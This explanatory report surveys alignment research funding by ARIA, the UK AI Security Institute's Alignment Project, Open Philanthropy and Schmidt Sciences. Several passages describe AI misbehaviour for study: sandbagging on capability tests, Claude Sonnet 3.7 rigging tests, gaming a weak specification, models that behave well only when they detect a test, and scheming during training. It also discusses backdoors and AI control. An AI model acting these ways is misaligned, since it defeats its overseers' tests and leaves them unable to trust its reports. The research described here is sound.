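Engineers deal with this by "assume-guarantee" reasoning, proving that each half stays within its limit as long as the other does. Myers and Capucci use double categories, which have two kinds of arrow. One kind can represent how components connect, and the other how a simpler model stands in for a more detailed one. With general rules for both, an engineer could replace the controller in the south without proving everything about the north again.

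In April 2026 Capucci and Myers published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions in this way. Ammann cited it in the programme's new thesis but did not say whether ARIA had funded it. Two years into the programme, the thesis still listed the common definition of the languages as a goal. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 active theory projects and at least seven closed ones, including Kosoy's. These numbers do not measure success, because a project may have closed only because its grant ended.

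### Why ARIA cancelled the machine learning grant

ARIA first offered to pay up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months preparing proposals for its machine learning grant. It then opened the competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. It also required the winner to set new standards of governance and security.

As the deadline approached, Dalrymple told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that he would probably choose nobody. The technology officer asked why they did not stop the competition at once. Dalrymple had not realised this was possible, but he quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive. He gave this account in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025.

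His reason was that AI had improved faster than he expected. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had surpassed his forecasts, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, showed the same pattern. He now thought ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop, such as drafting world models and searching for proofs.

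This was a good reason to stop under ARIA's own rules, since the agency is supposed to fund only what is unlikely to happen without it. But the grant would also have paid for a well-funded nonprofit with strict security and no AI product to sell, which commercial progress does not provide. The field lost a potential new institution as well as the research, and the teams that had spent months on proposals lost the chance to win the grant.

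### The end of the gatekeeper plan

The applications work depended on the machine learning work because teams in its second phase were to build on prototypes from both the tools and machine learning areas, according to Funds for Companies' description of the original call. ARIA dropped that phase early in 2026. It let the nine pilots run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well.

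ARIA gave another reason for this decision. It had wanted to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a safeguarded channel, at much less risk than through a general-purpose chatbot. It had assumed that developers might withhold AI with dangerous uses from the public, but concluded from progress at the frontier that this was wrong. A safeguarded channel does little to reduce risk if people can get similar abilities without the safeguards.

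Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and ARIA appointed Ammann as programme director. She had worked on the programme since before its launch and, according to ARIA, had effectively been running it with him. ARIA listed her as director in October 2026. By December, its programme page still carried the announcement of her appointment, but it no longer listed her in the team and named no other director.

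In the new thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann added a political reason for the change. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. This fits Dalrymple's model of the race, in which the safe route is worth taking only if both sides expect to take it. If ARIA's demonstrations could not create that expectation before the decisive systems arrived, the developers who mattered might not have used a gatekeeper even if it worked technically.

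However, ARIA's two reasons for changing course lead to different conclusions. If AI can soon do most of the modelling and proving unaided, a gatekeeper should become easier to build. The case for abandoning the gatekeeper therefore depends mainly on politics and timing, and ARIA published much less evidence for its political judgement than for its judgement about AI progress.

### Why cybersecurity?

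Dalrymple was already leaning towards cybersecurity in November 2025, when his leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. Kathleen Fisher, who was about to become ARIA's chief executive, had led a DARPA programme that proved parts of a helicopter's control software secure, and expert attackers then failed to break into it. The new direction closely matched her experience, but ARIA did not give her arrival as a reason for the change.

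In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, published in SoTA Letters, Ammann argued that AI that finds bugs helps attackers about as much as defenders, and that defenders also have to install each repair. She wanted proofs that rule out whole classes of bugs. The obstacle had been the labour required. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core of 9,300 lines, had taken about 27 person-years. By 2025 general-purpose models could produce verified programs for 82 per cent of the tasks in one proof language, 44 per cent in another and 27 per cent in a third.

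Cybersecurity also avoids much of the difficulty of building world models. ARIA limited its claim to "pure cyber", meaning attacks carried out by sending data to a machine. A program can respond to data in a limited number of ways, and in principle engineers can describe them all, which nobody can do for a human body or an economy. But ARIA estimated that these attacks account for only 30 to 40 per cent of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, since criminals also trick employees and tamper with suppliers. In practice, even a processor's behaviour is often described only in hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

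ARIA organised the work in eight-week cycles. Teams build and verify a piece of software for six weeks, an independent team attacks it for one, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The software is attacked because a proof can be correct even when its specification leaves out a real line of attack. ARIA expected teams of two to four people and allowed up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. A team that started on the planned date of 1 September 2026 has time for about eight cycles, so it could spend £1.6 million of its £2.5 million to £3.5 million grant on computing. By early December it could have finished only one cycle, too few to show whether the approach works at scale.

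The eight projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA has kept the call open to more teams, with a review every quarter.

AI companies may do part of the cybersecurity programme's work before ARIA does. In October 2026, researchers at Anthropic, working with a company called Theorem, reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs covered compiled code, the form that computers run, which ARIA had named as one of the harder targets beyond source code. Dalrymple cancelled the machine learning grant because industry was going to do the work anyway, and the same reasoning now weakens the case for part of the cybersecurity programme. The best argument for continuing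 is that ARIA also pays for independent attacks on the results and for getting verified software into use, which a company may have less reason to do for other people's infrastructure.

### Is this still alignment research?

Most of the cybersecurity work isn't alignment research under Christiano's definition, because it does not affect what an AI is trying to do. Provably secure code makes a phone harder for a rogue AI to break into, but it does not make the AI less rogue. Ammann had already accepted that her approach contains AI without changing its goals. In the new thesis, she treats alignment as something other people will have to provide, listing as an open question whether ARIA should assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable" until 2030.

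People who work on scalable oversight, which means helping humans supervise AI whose work they cannot check directly, have more reason to count the tools as alignment research. Ammann wants the interfaces to let a few people direct and audit a much larger group of AI agents. Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train models on the programme's proof tasks. A proof has to cover every input, so cheating is harder than with the tests that Claude Sonnet 3.7 rigged, but still possible. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Such training would also make the models more capable, so its overall effect on safety is uncertain.

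Safeguarded AI therefore diversified alignment research less than one might expect from its budget. It brought category theorists, verification specialists and lawyers into contact with AI safety, and it gave the field a public funder with its own view of what was neglected. Moving £18 million to theory and tools strengthened both. But ARIA has also committed £22 million, or 37 per cent of the programme's original budget, to work that mostly protects software from human or AI attackers. The project on containing agents and some of the oversight tools are adjacent to research on the aims of advanced AI, but most of the rest is cybersecurity.

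The theory projects are less varied than their 22 separate grants suggest. Ammann described categorical and diagrammatic mathematics as the programme's bet, and the projects were supposed to contribute to one common set of languages. If those languages prove too awkward for engineers or AI agents to use, much of the cohort's work will lose its intended purpose at once. Results such as Giacobbe's certificates could still be useful, because an engineer can use a supermartingale without adopting any category theory.

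## What did the UK's Alignment Project fund?

ARIA also backed the Alignment Project, a broader fund that supported 60 separate research projects instead of one common design. The UK AI Security Institute, a research body in the government's science and technology department, launched the fund on 30 July 2025. In its only round so far, the fund gave grants to economists, statisticians and physicists as well as to people who already worked on AI safety. The institute announced a second round for the summer of 2026 but did not open it.

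### Who paid

The fund started with just over £15 million. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the fund's first backers, including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Britain's main public research funder and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for start-ups working on alignment.

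The Alignment Project's first £15 million, worth about $20 million, was a lot of money for the field. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. Microsoft, the Australian government's AI safety institute and several smaller funders had joined, and OpenAI had given £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. OpenAI does most of its own alignment work in the mainstream, but it too made the portfolio argument. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, it wrote that AI developers have an advantage in research that needs leading models and a lot of computing power, but not in many other kinds of inquiry.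 It wanted outsiders to do "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods stop working as AI improves.

### Did company money affect the choice of projects?

OpenAI said its grant did not influence which projects were selected and only allowed the fund to support more of the projects already vetted. The timing fits this account, since the institute had planned to decide in November 2025 and at least one winner announced its grant more than a week before OpenAI announced its contribution.

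The rules allowed a corporate funder to favour certain projects, though that is not evidence that any did. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, each funder could "review and score applications according to their own criteria" and set its own contract terms. Anthropic and Amazon were backers before anyone had applied, and neither discussed selection in its public statements at the launch.

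Amazon's contribution may also have helped some kinds of research more than others. Its UK managing director said the computing credits would let researchers run control experiments and stress-test models. Credits are very useful for that work but do little for an economist trying to prove a theorem.

Another possible conflict of interest involved Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. He sat on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won a grant. The institute left final assessments to expert reviewers and a moderation board, but its application page has no rule for proposals from an adviser's organisation.

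### The research agenda

The institute wanted research on how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions, which is alignment in Christiano's sense. It also wanted research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out such actions even if they try. Researchers call this AI control, and it has more in common with ARIA's later work.

In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the UK AI Security Institute listed eleven areas, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical: information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, learning theory, guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmarks, post-training methods, and AI control. The first five are largely mathematical, and the last four mostly involve experiments on current models. The institute also referred applicants to lists of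 problems by Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so mainstream proposals were eligible too.

Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist and later a founder of Resolution, was especially keen to recruit theorists. He advertised the fund and an invitation-only conference to users of Lean, a program for checking proofs. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), he told them he wanted more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. Two of the fund's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, also argued for provable guarantees. Lincoln argued that a solution has to hold up under "optimization pressure", meaning that a capable system may in effect be searching for the solution's weak points.

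### Two problems from the theoretical end

The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* is about when people or weaker AI systems can reliably supervise stronger ones. Debate between AI systems shows both the promise and the difficulty of such supervision. Suppose one AI says that a calculation of a million steps ends in 7, and another says it ends in 8. The judge cannot repeat the calculation but can ask both for the result at the halfway point. If their answers differ, they first diverged in the first half; otherwise, they diverged in the second. The judge repeats this on that half, and after about 20 questions only one step is left, which the judge can check.

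An honest debater who knows every intermediate result therefore always wins. Real arguments are harder because a dishonest debater might offer a thousand-step argument containing one mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but still has to say which step is wrong, and a guess will be right only one time in a thousand. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A theorist could help by finding rules of debate that avoid it, or by proving that no rules can avoid it for some kinds of question. With such a proof, developers would know not to rely on debate for those questions.

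Economists could study what happens when debaters fall short of perfect play. Much existing theory models the shortfall as a limit on computation. The UK AI Security Institute asked whether behavioural economics or other fields offer models of limited rationality that predict meaningfully different behaviour.

They can, as a small example shows. Suppose a debater earns 1 point for arguing honestly and 0.9 for lying. A perfect player is always honest. In a model that economists often use for imperfect players, the odds of choosing the better option are instead

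e^(k × gap) to 1,

where the gap is the difference in points and k measures how strongly the player responds to it. If k is 10, the gap of 0.1 gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the debater is honest only 73 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.5 would raise this to more than 99 per cent. So it is not enough to prove that honesty pays; a designer also needs to know by how much, and how closely a real neural network follows either model.

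### How the institute chose

The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants first submitted a short expression of interest. The institute assessed these for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and shortlisted 101 proposals. Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to develop a full application with a research sponsor, an expert who helped it improve its plan and budget. A panel independent of the sponsors assessed the full applications, and 60 projects won grants.

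The first stage eliminated about seven in eight applications, while around 60 per cent of the shortlisted teams succeeded. If the institute kept to its published timetable, which allowed one week between the deadline and the shortlist, assessors had to review more than 100 proposals a day. The fund hoped to attract newcomers, but a physicist with a promising idea and little knowledge of AI safety had to pass this hardest stage before getting expert help.

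The criteria also included "clear, tangible outputs", which are easier to promise for a new benchmark than for a search for the right definition. The institute normally paid monthly in arrears, once a grantee had reported on agreed milestones. A university can usually cover a salary while it waits, but an independent researcher may not be able to. The institute allowed one advance payment in exceptional cases.

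The 60 winning projects came from 8 countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The £27 million total works out to an average of £450,000 per project, though the average cash grant was lower if the total includes Amazon's computing credits.

### Ten of the projects

The institute and three participating organisations (Stanford University, the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen and CIFAR) have described ten of the projects. The table lists the field each project's main method comes from. A project counts as theoretical if its main planned product is a proof, a mathematical model or a statistical framework, and as empirical if that product is a working system, a dataset or an experiment. Mixed projects give substantial weight to both.

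| Subject | Leaders | Field | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives for AI agents | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Economics | Theoretical |
| Safety guarantees for groups of AI agents | Zhijing Jin | Game theory | Theoretical |
| How training produces misaligned AI | Ben Van Roy | Learning theory | Theoretical |
| Reliability of corrective training | Linglong Kong | Statistics | Theoretical |
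| Very rare failures | Bei Jiang | Statistics | Theoretical |
| Data on human preferences | John Duchi | Statistics | Unclear |
| More predictable training | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics | Mixed |
| Simulated data for studying learning | Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Mixed |
| Models that notice tests | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Computer science | Empirical |
| "Scientist AI", designed to be safe | LawZero | Computer science | Empirical |

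Five of the ten projects are theoretical, two are empirical and two are mixed. The description of Duchi's is too brief to classify. Eight draw mainly on fields other than conventional computer science, if learning theory counts as one of those fields. The ten are a poor sample of the other 50, because the institute picked three to illustrate the fund's range and four are the Canadian awards. They show that the fund supported theory and work from other disciplines, but not that most of its money went to either.

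The Alignment Project also funded mainstream work. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an experimental paper on a way of training language models to behave well, credits both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published its own research on how far this technique generalises, so the area was not neglected.

### Incentives for an AI that hides its abilities

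Bergemann, an economist at Yale, and Morris, at MIT, work on mechanism design, the study of how to write rules so that people with private information and their own aims still produce a good result. An auction is the standard example. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (2026), written with Andrew Koh of Columbia University and Google DeepMind, applies the theory to AI agents whose goals and abilities their users do not know. It starts from the observation that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

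A developer might plan to let weak models work unsupervised but supervise strong ones. If a model values working unsupervised at 5 and working under supervision at 2, a strong model will do better by failing the developer's tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The developer can remove this incentive by giving models that reveal their strength an extra reward worth 3. Alternatively, it can supervise weak models too, but then it loses the benefit of leaving harmless models unsupervised. The developer can catch a weak model that claims to be strong by setting it a task that only a strong model could do.

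The paper derives a general condition that determines which policies a designer can enforce with such incentives. The agent has to report honestly and then follow instructions, so the rules must discourage lying, disobedience, and combinations of the two. Another application is scoring several agents against one another's reports.

This work is useful only if the designer can offer something the AI values and the AI responds to incentives roughly as the theory assumes. Bergemann and colleagues called the paper preliminary and its applications stylised, and a natural next step would be to test the theory on real models. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), published the next month, extends the framework to agents that act repeatedly, so that an agent's report can change the rules it faces later. It also traces the economics of alignment back to at least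 2019, when Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield treated alignment as a problem of incomplete contracts. The fund therefore strengthened a small existing line of research by bringing in two very prominent economists.

### Why training produces one model and not another

Van Roy's project aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI that poses a catastrophic risk. For example, it might describe what happens when human raters reward the correct answer to 99 questions out of 100 but prefer a flattering mistake on the last. An AI that tries to be right scores 99, and one that tries to please the raters scores 100. Training favours the second, even though both give the same answers to the other 99 questions. A general theory would have to establish when such a small difference makes a system dangerous and when it is harmless.

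Duchi leads a related project with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, they will study what data AI agents need to reflect honest human preferences. In the example, they would look for a way to collect ratings that removes the advantage of flattery.

Silverstein and Ganguli, also at Stanford, are working on the training method itself. An ordinary optimiser behaves like a ball rolling downhill with friction. It settles at some low point on the model's error surface, but which one is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which behaves more like a ball without friction. The ball never settles, but physicists can calculate how likely it is to be in each region.

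Symmetries can hold such a system back, much as a planet's angular momentum stops it falling into the sun. The project will test whether a change to the attention blocks of transformers, the networks behind language models, makes training faster. It will also test whether the researchers can steer training towards what the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* calls "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". Steering is the most doubtful step, because even if researchers know how likely each setting of a model's parameters is, they still have to find out which settings produce aligned behaviour, and aligned solutions may not always be more complex.

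### Models that notice tests

The ELLIS project is closest to mainstream alignment research. The ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that the grant would pay five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. They plan to publish benchmarks, ways of detecting test awareness inside a model, recipes for training test-aware models, and software for reducing test awareness.

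A safety test can be very misleading if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model behaves badly in 2 per cent of real conversations, but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will only make them more confident in the wrong figure. This project uses ordinary experimental methods, but it deals with the assumption that models behave the same way in tests as in real use, on which much of the field's other experimental work depends.

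### The Canadian awards

CIFAR funded four projects through its own research programme with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, so not all of the fund's backers pooled their money. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reported that each project would receive 165,000 Canadian dollars (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year.

Jiang, at the University of Alberta, will adapt statistical methods for rare events to language models. If a model passes 10,000 random tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. That would allow 300 failures in a million conversations a day. Statisticians can often get a better estimate by testing dangerous situations more heavily and then correcting for how rarely they occur. If risky requests make up 1 in 100,000 conversations and the model fails on 4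 per cent of them, they contribute 4 failures per 10 million conversations. Random testing would almost never find these failures, but a few hundred tests on risky requests would give a reasonable estimate of their rate. The method requires testers to know which requests are risky, and it gives the wrong answer if the model detects the tests and behaves differently.

Kong, also at Alberta, is studying whether developers can rely on further training to correct bad behaviour that appears after they release a model. A negative answer would be valuable because it would show that developers need more fundamental safeguards. Jin, at the University of Toronto, is using game theory to look for provable guarantees when several AI agents work together.

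Kahn, a physicist at Toronto, will train models on simulated data from high-energy physics. Physicists know exactly which quantities produced the simulated data, so they can check whether a model has recovered them. With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a language model has learned the process that generates the text or only its surface patterns, because nobody fully knows that process. The project could help test general theories of learning, but it is less directly related to alignment than the other three.

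### The second round

In February 2026 the government and the UK AI Security Institute said that applications for a second round would open that summer, and in March the institute still expected this, according to its website. By August, the institute's page *The Alignment Project* listed applications as closed and added, "We are unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The notice gave no reason and named no replacement, though the institute said it expected to run further academic grant programmes and directed researchers to its general grants page.

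The missing round matters most for the people the fund brought in from other disciplines. The institute expected most projects to last 6 to 24 months, with one year as the default, so many grants will probably run out during 2027. Junior researchers who moved into the field on one-year grants have more to lose than Bergemann, Morris and other established professors, who can return to their usual funders. Those funders may not want to pay for alignment research, though.

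## What did private funders ask theorists to propose?

Private funders mostly wanted theory that could make testable predictions about language models. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ranked such work among its favourites in 2025, but it held research on the nature of agency, and wholly new plans for aligning superintelligence, to a higher standard. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that supports academic research, did not hold theory to a higher standard in 2026, but it framed nearly all its questions around current systems.

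### The calls before 2025

In late 2021, Open Philanthropy limited its main call for alignment research to projects that worked with deep learning systems. The *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million over two years for work in four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback on tasks too difficult for people to judge, interpretability, and making AI truthful and honest. Theorists had limited room to apply. Under the last direction, for example, they could develop definitions if these were useful for machine learning research. Open Philanthropy acknowledged in a footnote that someone might instead argue from a system's internals or training that its goals would stay acceptable without further human feedback, but the call did not focus on such approaches.

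OpenAI's Superalignment grants followed in December 2023. With support from Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, the company offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman systems. Its suggested subjects included interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, which concerns whether a strong model can learn from a weaker model's imperfect answers and become more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers could run the experiments on existing systems, although the worry was about future ones. OpenAI disbanded the team behind the grants in May 2024.

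### Stars and daggers

Open Philanthropy's next call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), was much larger. Staff expected to spend about $40 million over five months, on grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. They divided technical safety research into 21 areas, marking their favourites with stars and those where they would set a high bar with daggers. They advised applicants who had a choice to avoid areas with daggers and ideally to pick one with a star.

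At most four of the 21 areas could be called theoretical: estimating rare misbehaviour, inductive biases, conceptual clarity about the risks, and "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence.

| | Star | No mark | Dagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four theoretical areas | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other 17 areas | 7 | 9 | 1 |

Theory therefore made up about a fifth of the list but had two of its three daggers. These counts depend on what is classed as theory. A moonshot could be a programme of experiments, and much of the work on conceptual clarity would be essays about strategy. If only the two most mathematical areas count, theory had one star and no daggers, so the high bar applied more to philosophy and speculation than to mathematics.

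### Estimating rare misbehaviour

The starred theoretical area concerned harmful outputs that are too rare for random testing to find. In the detailed guide to the call, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), staff called it a favourite "for researchers with strong theoretical backgrounds". They did not add this qualification to the stars for areas such as jailbreaks and backdoors.

Bei Jiang's work for the Alignment Project starts from situations testers already know are risky. Open Philanthropy was more interested in activation extrapolation, a method that might work even when nobody knows what triggers the harmful behaviour. Researchers record a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, fit a statistical description to it, and calculate how often the activity would reach a level that produces harmful output.

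Suppose a model does something harmful whenever a certain internal score is more than five standard deviations above its average. A researcher who measures the score on 1,000 prompts will probably never see the harm, but can fit a curve to the measurements and estimate the chance of harm from its tail. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance is about 3 in 10 million. If they follow a logistic distribution, another bell-shaped curve with thicker tails, it is about 1 in 9,000, or 400 times as high. The two curves look similar near the middle, where almost all the measurements fall.

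A theorist therefore needs good reasons for choosing one curve over another. Open Philanthropy also preferred test cases in which researchers could still check their estimates against a brute-force count of the rare events. This makes the work unusually easy to judge for theoretical research, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 400 has plainly failed.

### Inductive biases

A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to favour one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. For example, a model trained to continue the sequence 2, 4, 8 could answer 16, by doubling, or 14, by adding 2, then 4, then 6. Open Philanthropy left this area unmarked, but it particularly wanted to know how likely training is to produce scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing its own. An honest model and a scheming one could give identical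 answers throughout training, so developers could not tell them apart by their answers alone.

Applicants could study how real networks differ from the idealised ones in singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the shape of a model's error surface determines what it learns. They could work out which logical circuits a network learns easily, or how later training on human ratings changes the biases of the original training. They could try to explain why networks perform much better in practice than worst-case theory guarantees.

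Anyone attempting that explanation had to deal with the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a learner has seen the correct yes-or-no answers for three of four possible inputs. The fourth answer could be either, so averaged over both possibilities, every learner gets it right half the time. A theory of why networks succeed therefore has to address real-world data as well as networks.

Open Philanthropy required theorists to avoid relying heavily on unrealistic assumptions and to check that real neural networks did not commonly violate their claims. Staff preferred regular experiments, on small models first and on language models as soon as possible. They thought experiments were usually a more sensible way than theory to answer questions about today's models. They wanted theory for questions that experiments alone cannot settle, such as whether any input would make a model misbehave, and they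 expected theory to become more important as AI advanced.

These conditions suit a theory of how networks learn, because a prediction that fails on a small network is unlikely to hold for a large one. They would suit agent foundations poorly, because that field deliberately assumes an idealised, unrealistic agent.

### The areas with daggers

Open Philanthropy listed agent foundations under "conceptual clarity" and said it might support research on what makes something an agent, which superintelligent minds would remain stable when they reflect on themselves, and whether an AI represents its goals separately from its beliefs. It asked for a strong record of progress in philosophically difficult subjects and, where possible, a connection with experiments. For example, researchers could test a definition of agency in a simulation where simple agents emerge without anyone designing them.

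The same area invited essays by people who knew the debates well. The essays could criticise an existing research agenda, investigate how a catastrophe could happen, or work out when people could safely hand alignment research over to AI. Open Philanthropy preferred critics who had done the technical work they were writing about. This would improve the essays, but it also favours people who believed in an agenda enough to work on it.

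Moonshots were for "entirely novel agendas" that might work on systems far beyond human ability. Applicants needed a strong record in a difficult field with little feedback, a specific danger to address, and a strong case that the central problems were tractable, with some opportunity for real-world feedback. Tractability is hard to show for an untried idea, because showing it requires doing much of the research first.

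Open Philanthropy offered planning grants of three or six months. Recipients could develop their proposals, talk to advisers, look for co-founders and occasionally run a small pilot. This seems a sensible way to learn more about a speculative idea before funding the whole project.

### Why the bar was high

One reason for the daggers was the subjects' poor record. Open Philanthropy wrote that conceptual work had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability". It used the same words about the third area with a dagger, the design of more transparent language models, which is mostly engineering. Its wariness therefore extended beyond theory to other subjects that had attracted many enthusiastic people and produced little. MIRI's retreat from agent foundations supported this view. Open Philanthropy also wrote that the topic of moonshots had "failed to make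 clear progress", especially on methods efficient enough to compete with ordinary training.

Open Philanthropy's other reason for caution was that its staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. They also acknowledged that the whole list was biased towards areas they knew. Uncertainty about how to judge proposals is an honest reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about whether the research is worth doing, and a funder can fix the problem by hiring.

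Jake Mendel had spent most of his time on "wacky theory math ideas" before becoming a grantmaker there, a job he described in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (Mendel, 2025). A colleague commented that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less effective grants in theory and interpretability, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. Even so, the team had only three people investigating grants in a year when it expected to award more than $140 million, or about $47 million per person.

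A critic who had held three calls with the funder reached a similar conclusion in the discussion under Mendel's post. The critic thought Coefficient Giving was able to fund work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly did not, because few of its grantmakers understood the arguments for it. The critic also partly blamed the theorists, who were often bad at explaining the case for experimental work in terms its supporters would accept, which gave grantmakers less reason to trust them. The critic had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten people who might help. Many of them would rather do regranting, where a funder gives individuals a budget to award on their own judgement, than leave their research.

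The high bar may also have discouraged the proposals that could have justified lowering it. Open Philanthropy told people with more than one idea to avoid the topics marked with daggers, so a mathematician who could work on either agency or rare misbehaviour had good reason to choose rare misbehaviour. Mendel wrote that he spent most of his time trying to get better proposals, partly by writing calls like this one. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff complained that funders received no promising applications for most of the activities they wanted to support. A shortage of good proposals on a topic is weak evidence against it when the funder has advised people to propose something else.

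In the call, Open Philanthropy argued that keeping superhuman AI safe seemed to require "fundamental research toward a more principled theory". Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), an earlier version of the page, added that such research often takes years or even decades to become useful, but that there might still be enough time. Yet Open Philanthropy marked the area most directly concerned with superintelligence with a dagger. The best defence of this choice is that an important problem is not necessarily tractable, and that the starred work on rare misbehaviour was a step towards the theory Open Philanthropy wanted.

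### What Open Philanthropy funded

The clearest example of a grant for theory is one to the University of Texas at Austin. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists $1.65 million over three years for Scott Aaronson's research on AI safety and computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. In *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, Aaronson wrote that he planned to spend the money on students and postdoctoral researchers, who would study interpretability, how models behave on unfamiliar data, and cryptographic backdoors, hidden triggers in a model that are as hard to find as a good code is to break.

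Aaronson also wanted the group to act as a "consulting shop", where anyone working on alignment could bring a problem in theoretical computer science. This could make theory useful to experimenters sooner than a separate research agenda would. In reply to a sceptical reader, Aaronson accepted that theory would probably play a smaller role than experiment, but he repeated an argument he had heard from Ilya Sutskever and others when he joined OpenAI in 2022, that "we tried it and it worked" is no longer good enough where safety is concerned.

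It is unclear whether Aaronson's grant came from the 2025 call. Good Ventures labels a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit best known for work on AI control, as coming from the call, but its entry for Aaronson's grant has no such label. Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) records two grants for work on singular learning theory, totalling $1.557 million, but Open Philanthropy made them in January, before the call opened. A notice reposted by Granted AI, a directory of funding opportunities, describes a project of Huan Sun's on the basic limits of transformers. One such limit is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A. Sun's other project, on agents that operate computers, is mainstream.

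Some money for mathematical work came through conversation. Formal verification was not among the 21 areas, but Mendel recalled Jason Gross asking him for $10,000 for computing. Mendel encouraged him to propose something bigger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, which later worked with Anthropic on verifying open-source libraries. A funder's written list of priorities therefore doesn't show everything it will support, particularly when one grantmaker knows a subject well.

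The grants to Aaronson and Timaeus total $3.2 million, about 2 per cent of the more than $150 million that the technical safety team awarded in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*. This share is close to a minimum, because Mendel's colleague credited him with dozens of projects in theory and interpretability. If the call's $40 million had been divided evenly among its 21 areas, the four theoretical ones would have received $7.6 million, or 19 per cent, but the true share was probably lower because of the daggers. A tenth is a reasonable guess, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, since a single $5 million grant would change the share by more than 12 percentage points. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution in 2026 was four times the call's planned budget.

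### Schmidt Sciences

Schmidt Sciences, funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, is a much smaller funder of AI safety than Coefficient Giving. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 27 grants from Schmidt Sciences in 2025, worth $10 million, and about $400 million in public grants from Coefficient Giving, though the latter figure covers much more than technical research. For its next round, Schmidt Sciences (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million, and larger ones of $1 million to $5 million or more, for one to three years. It was most interested in ambitious proposals for the larger grants and preferred collaborations between laboratories.

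Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) compares the development of leading AI models to alchemy and sets out three aims for researchers. The first is to find out why models learn goals that fail under new conditions, and to forecast when this will happen. The second is to develop tests and corrections that still work outside the conditions in which they were designed. The third is to find ways to oversee systems more capable than their supervisors, and to manage the risks that arise when many AI systems interact.

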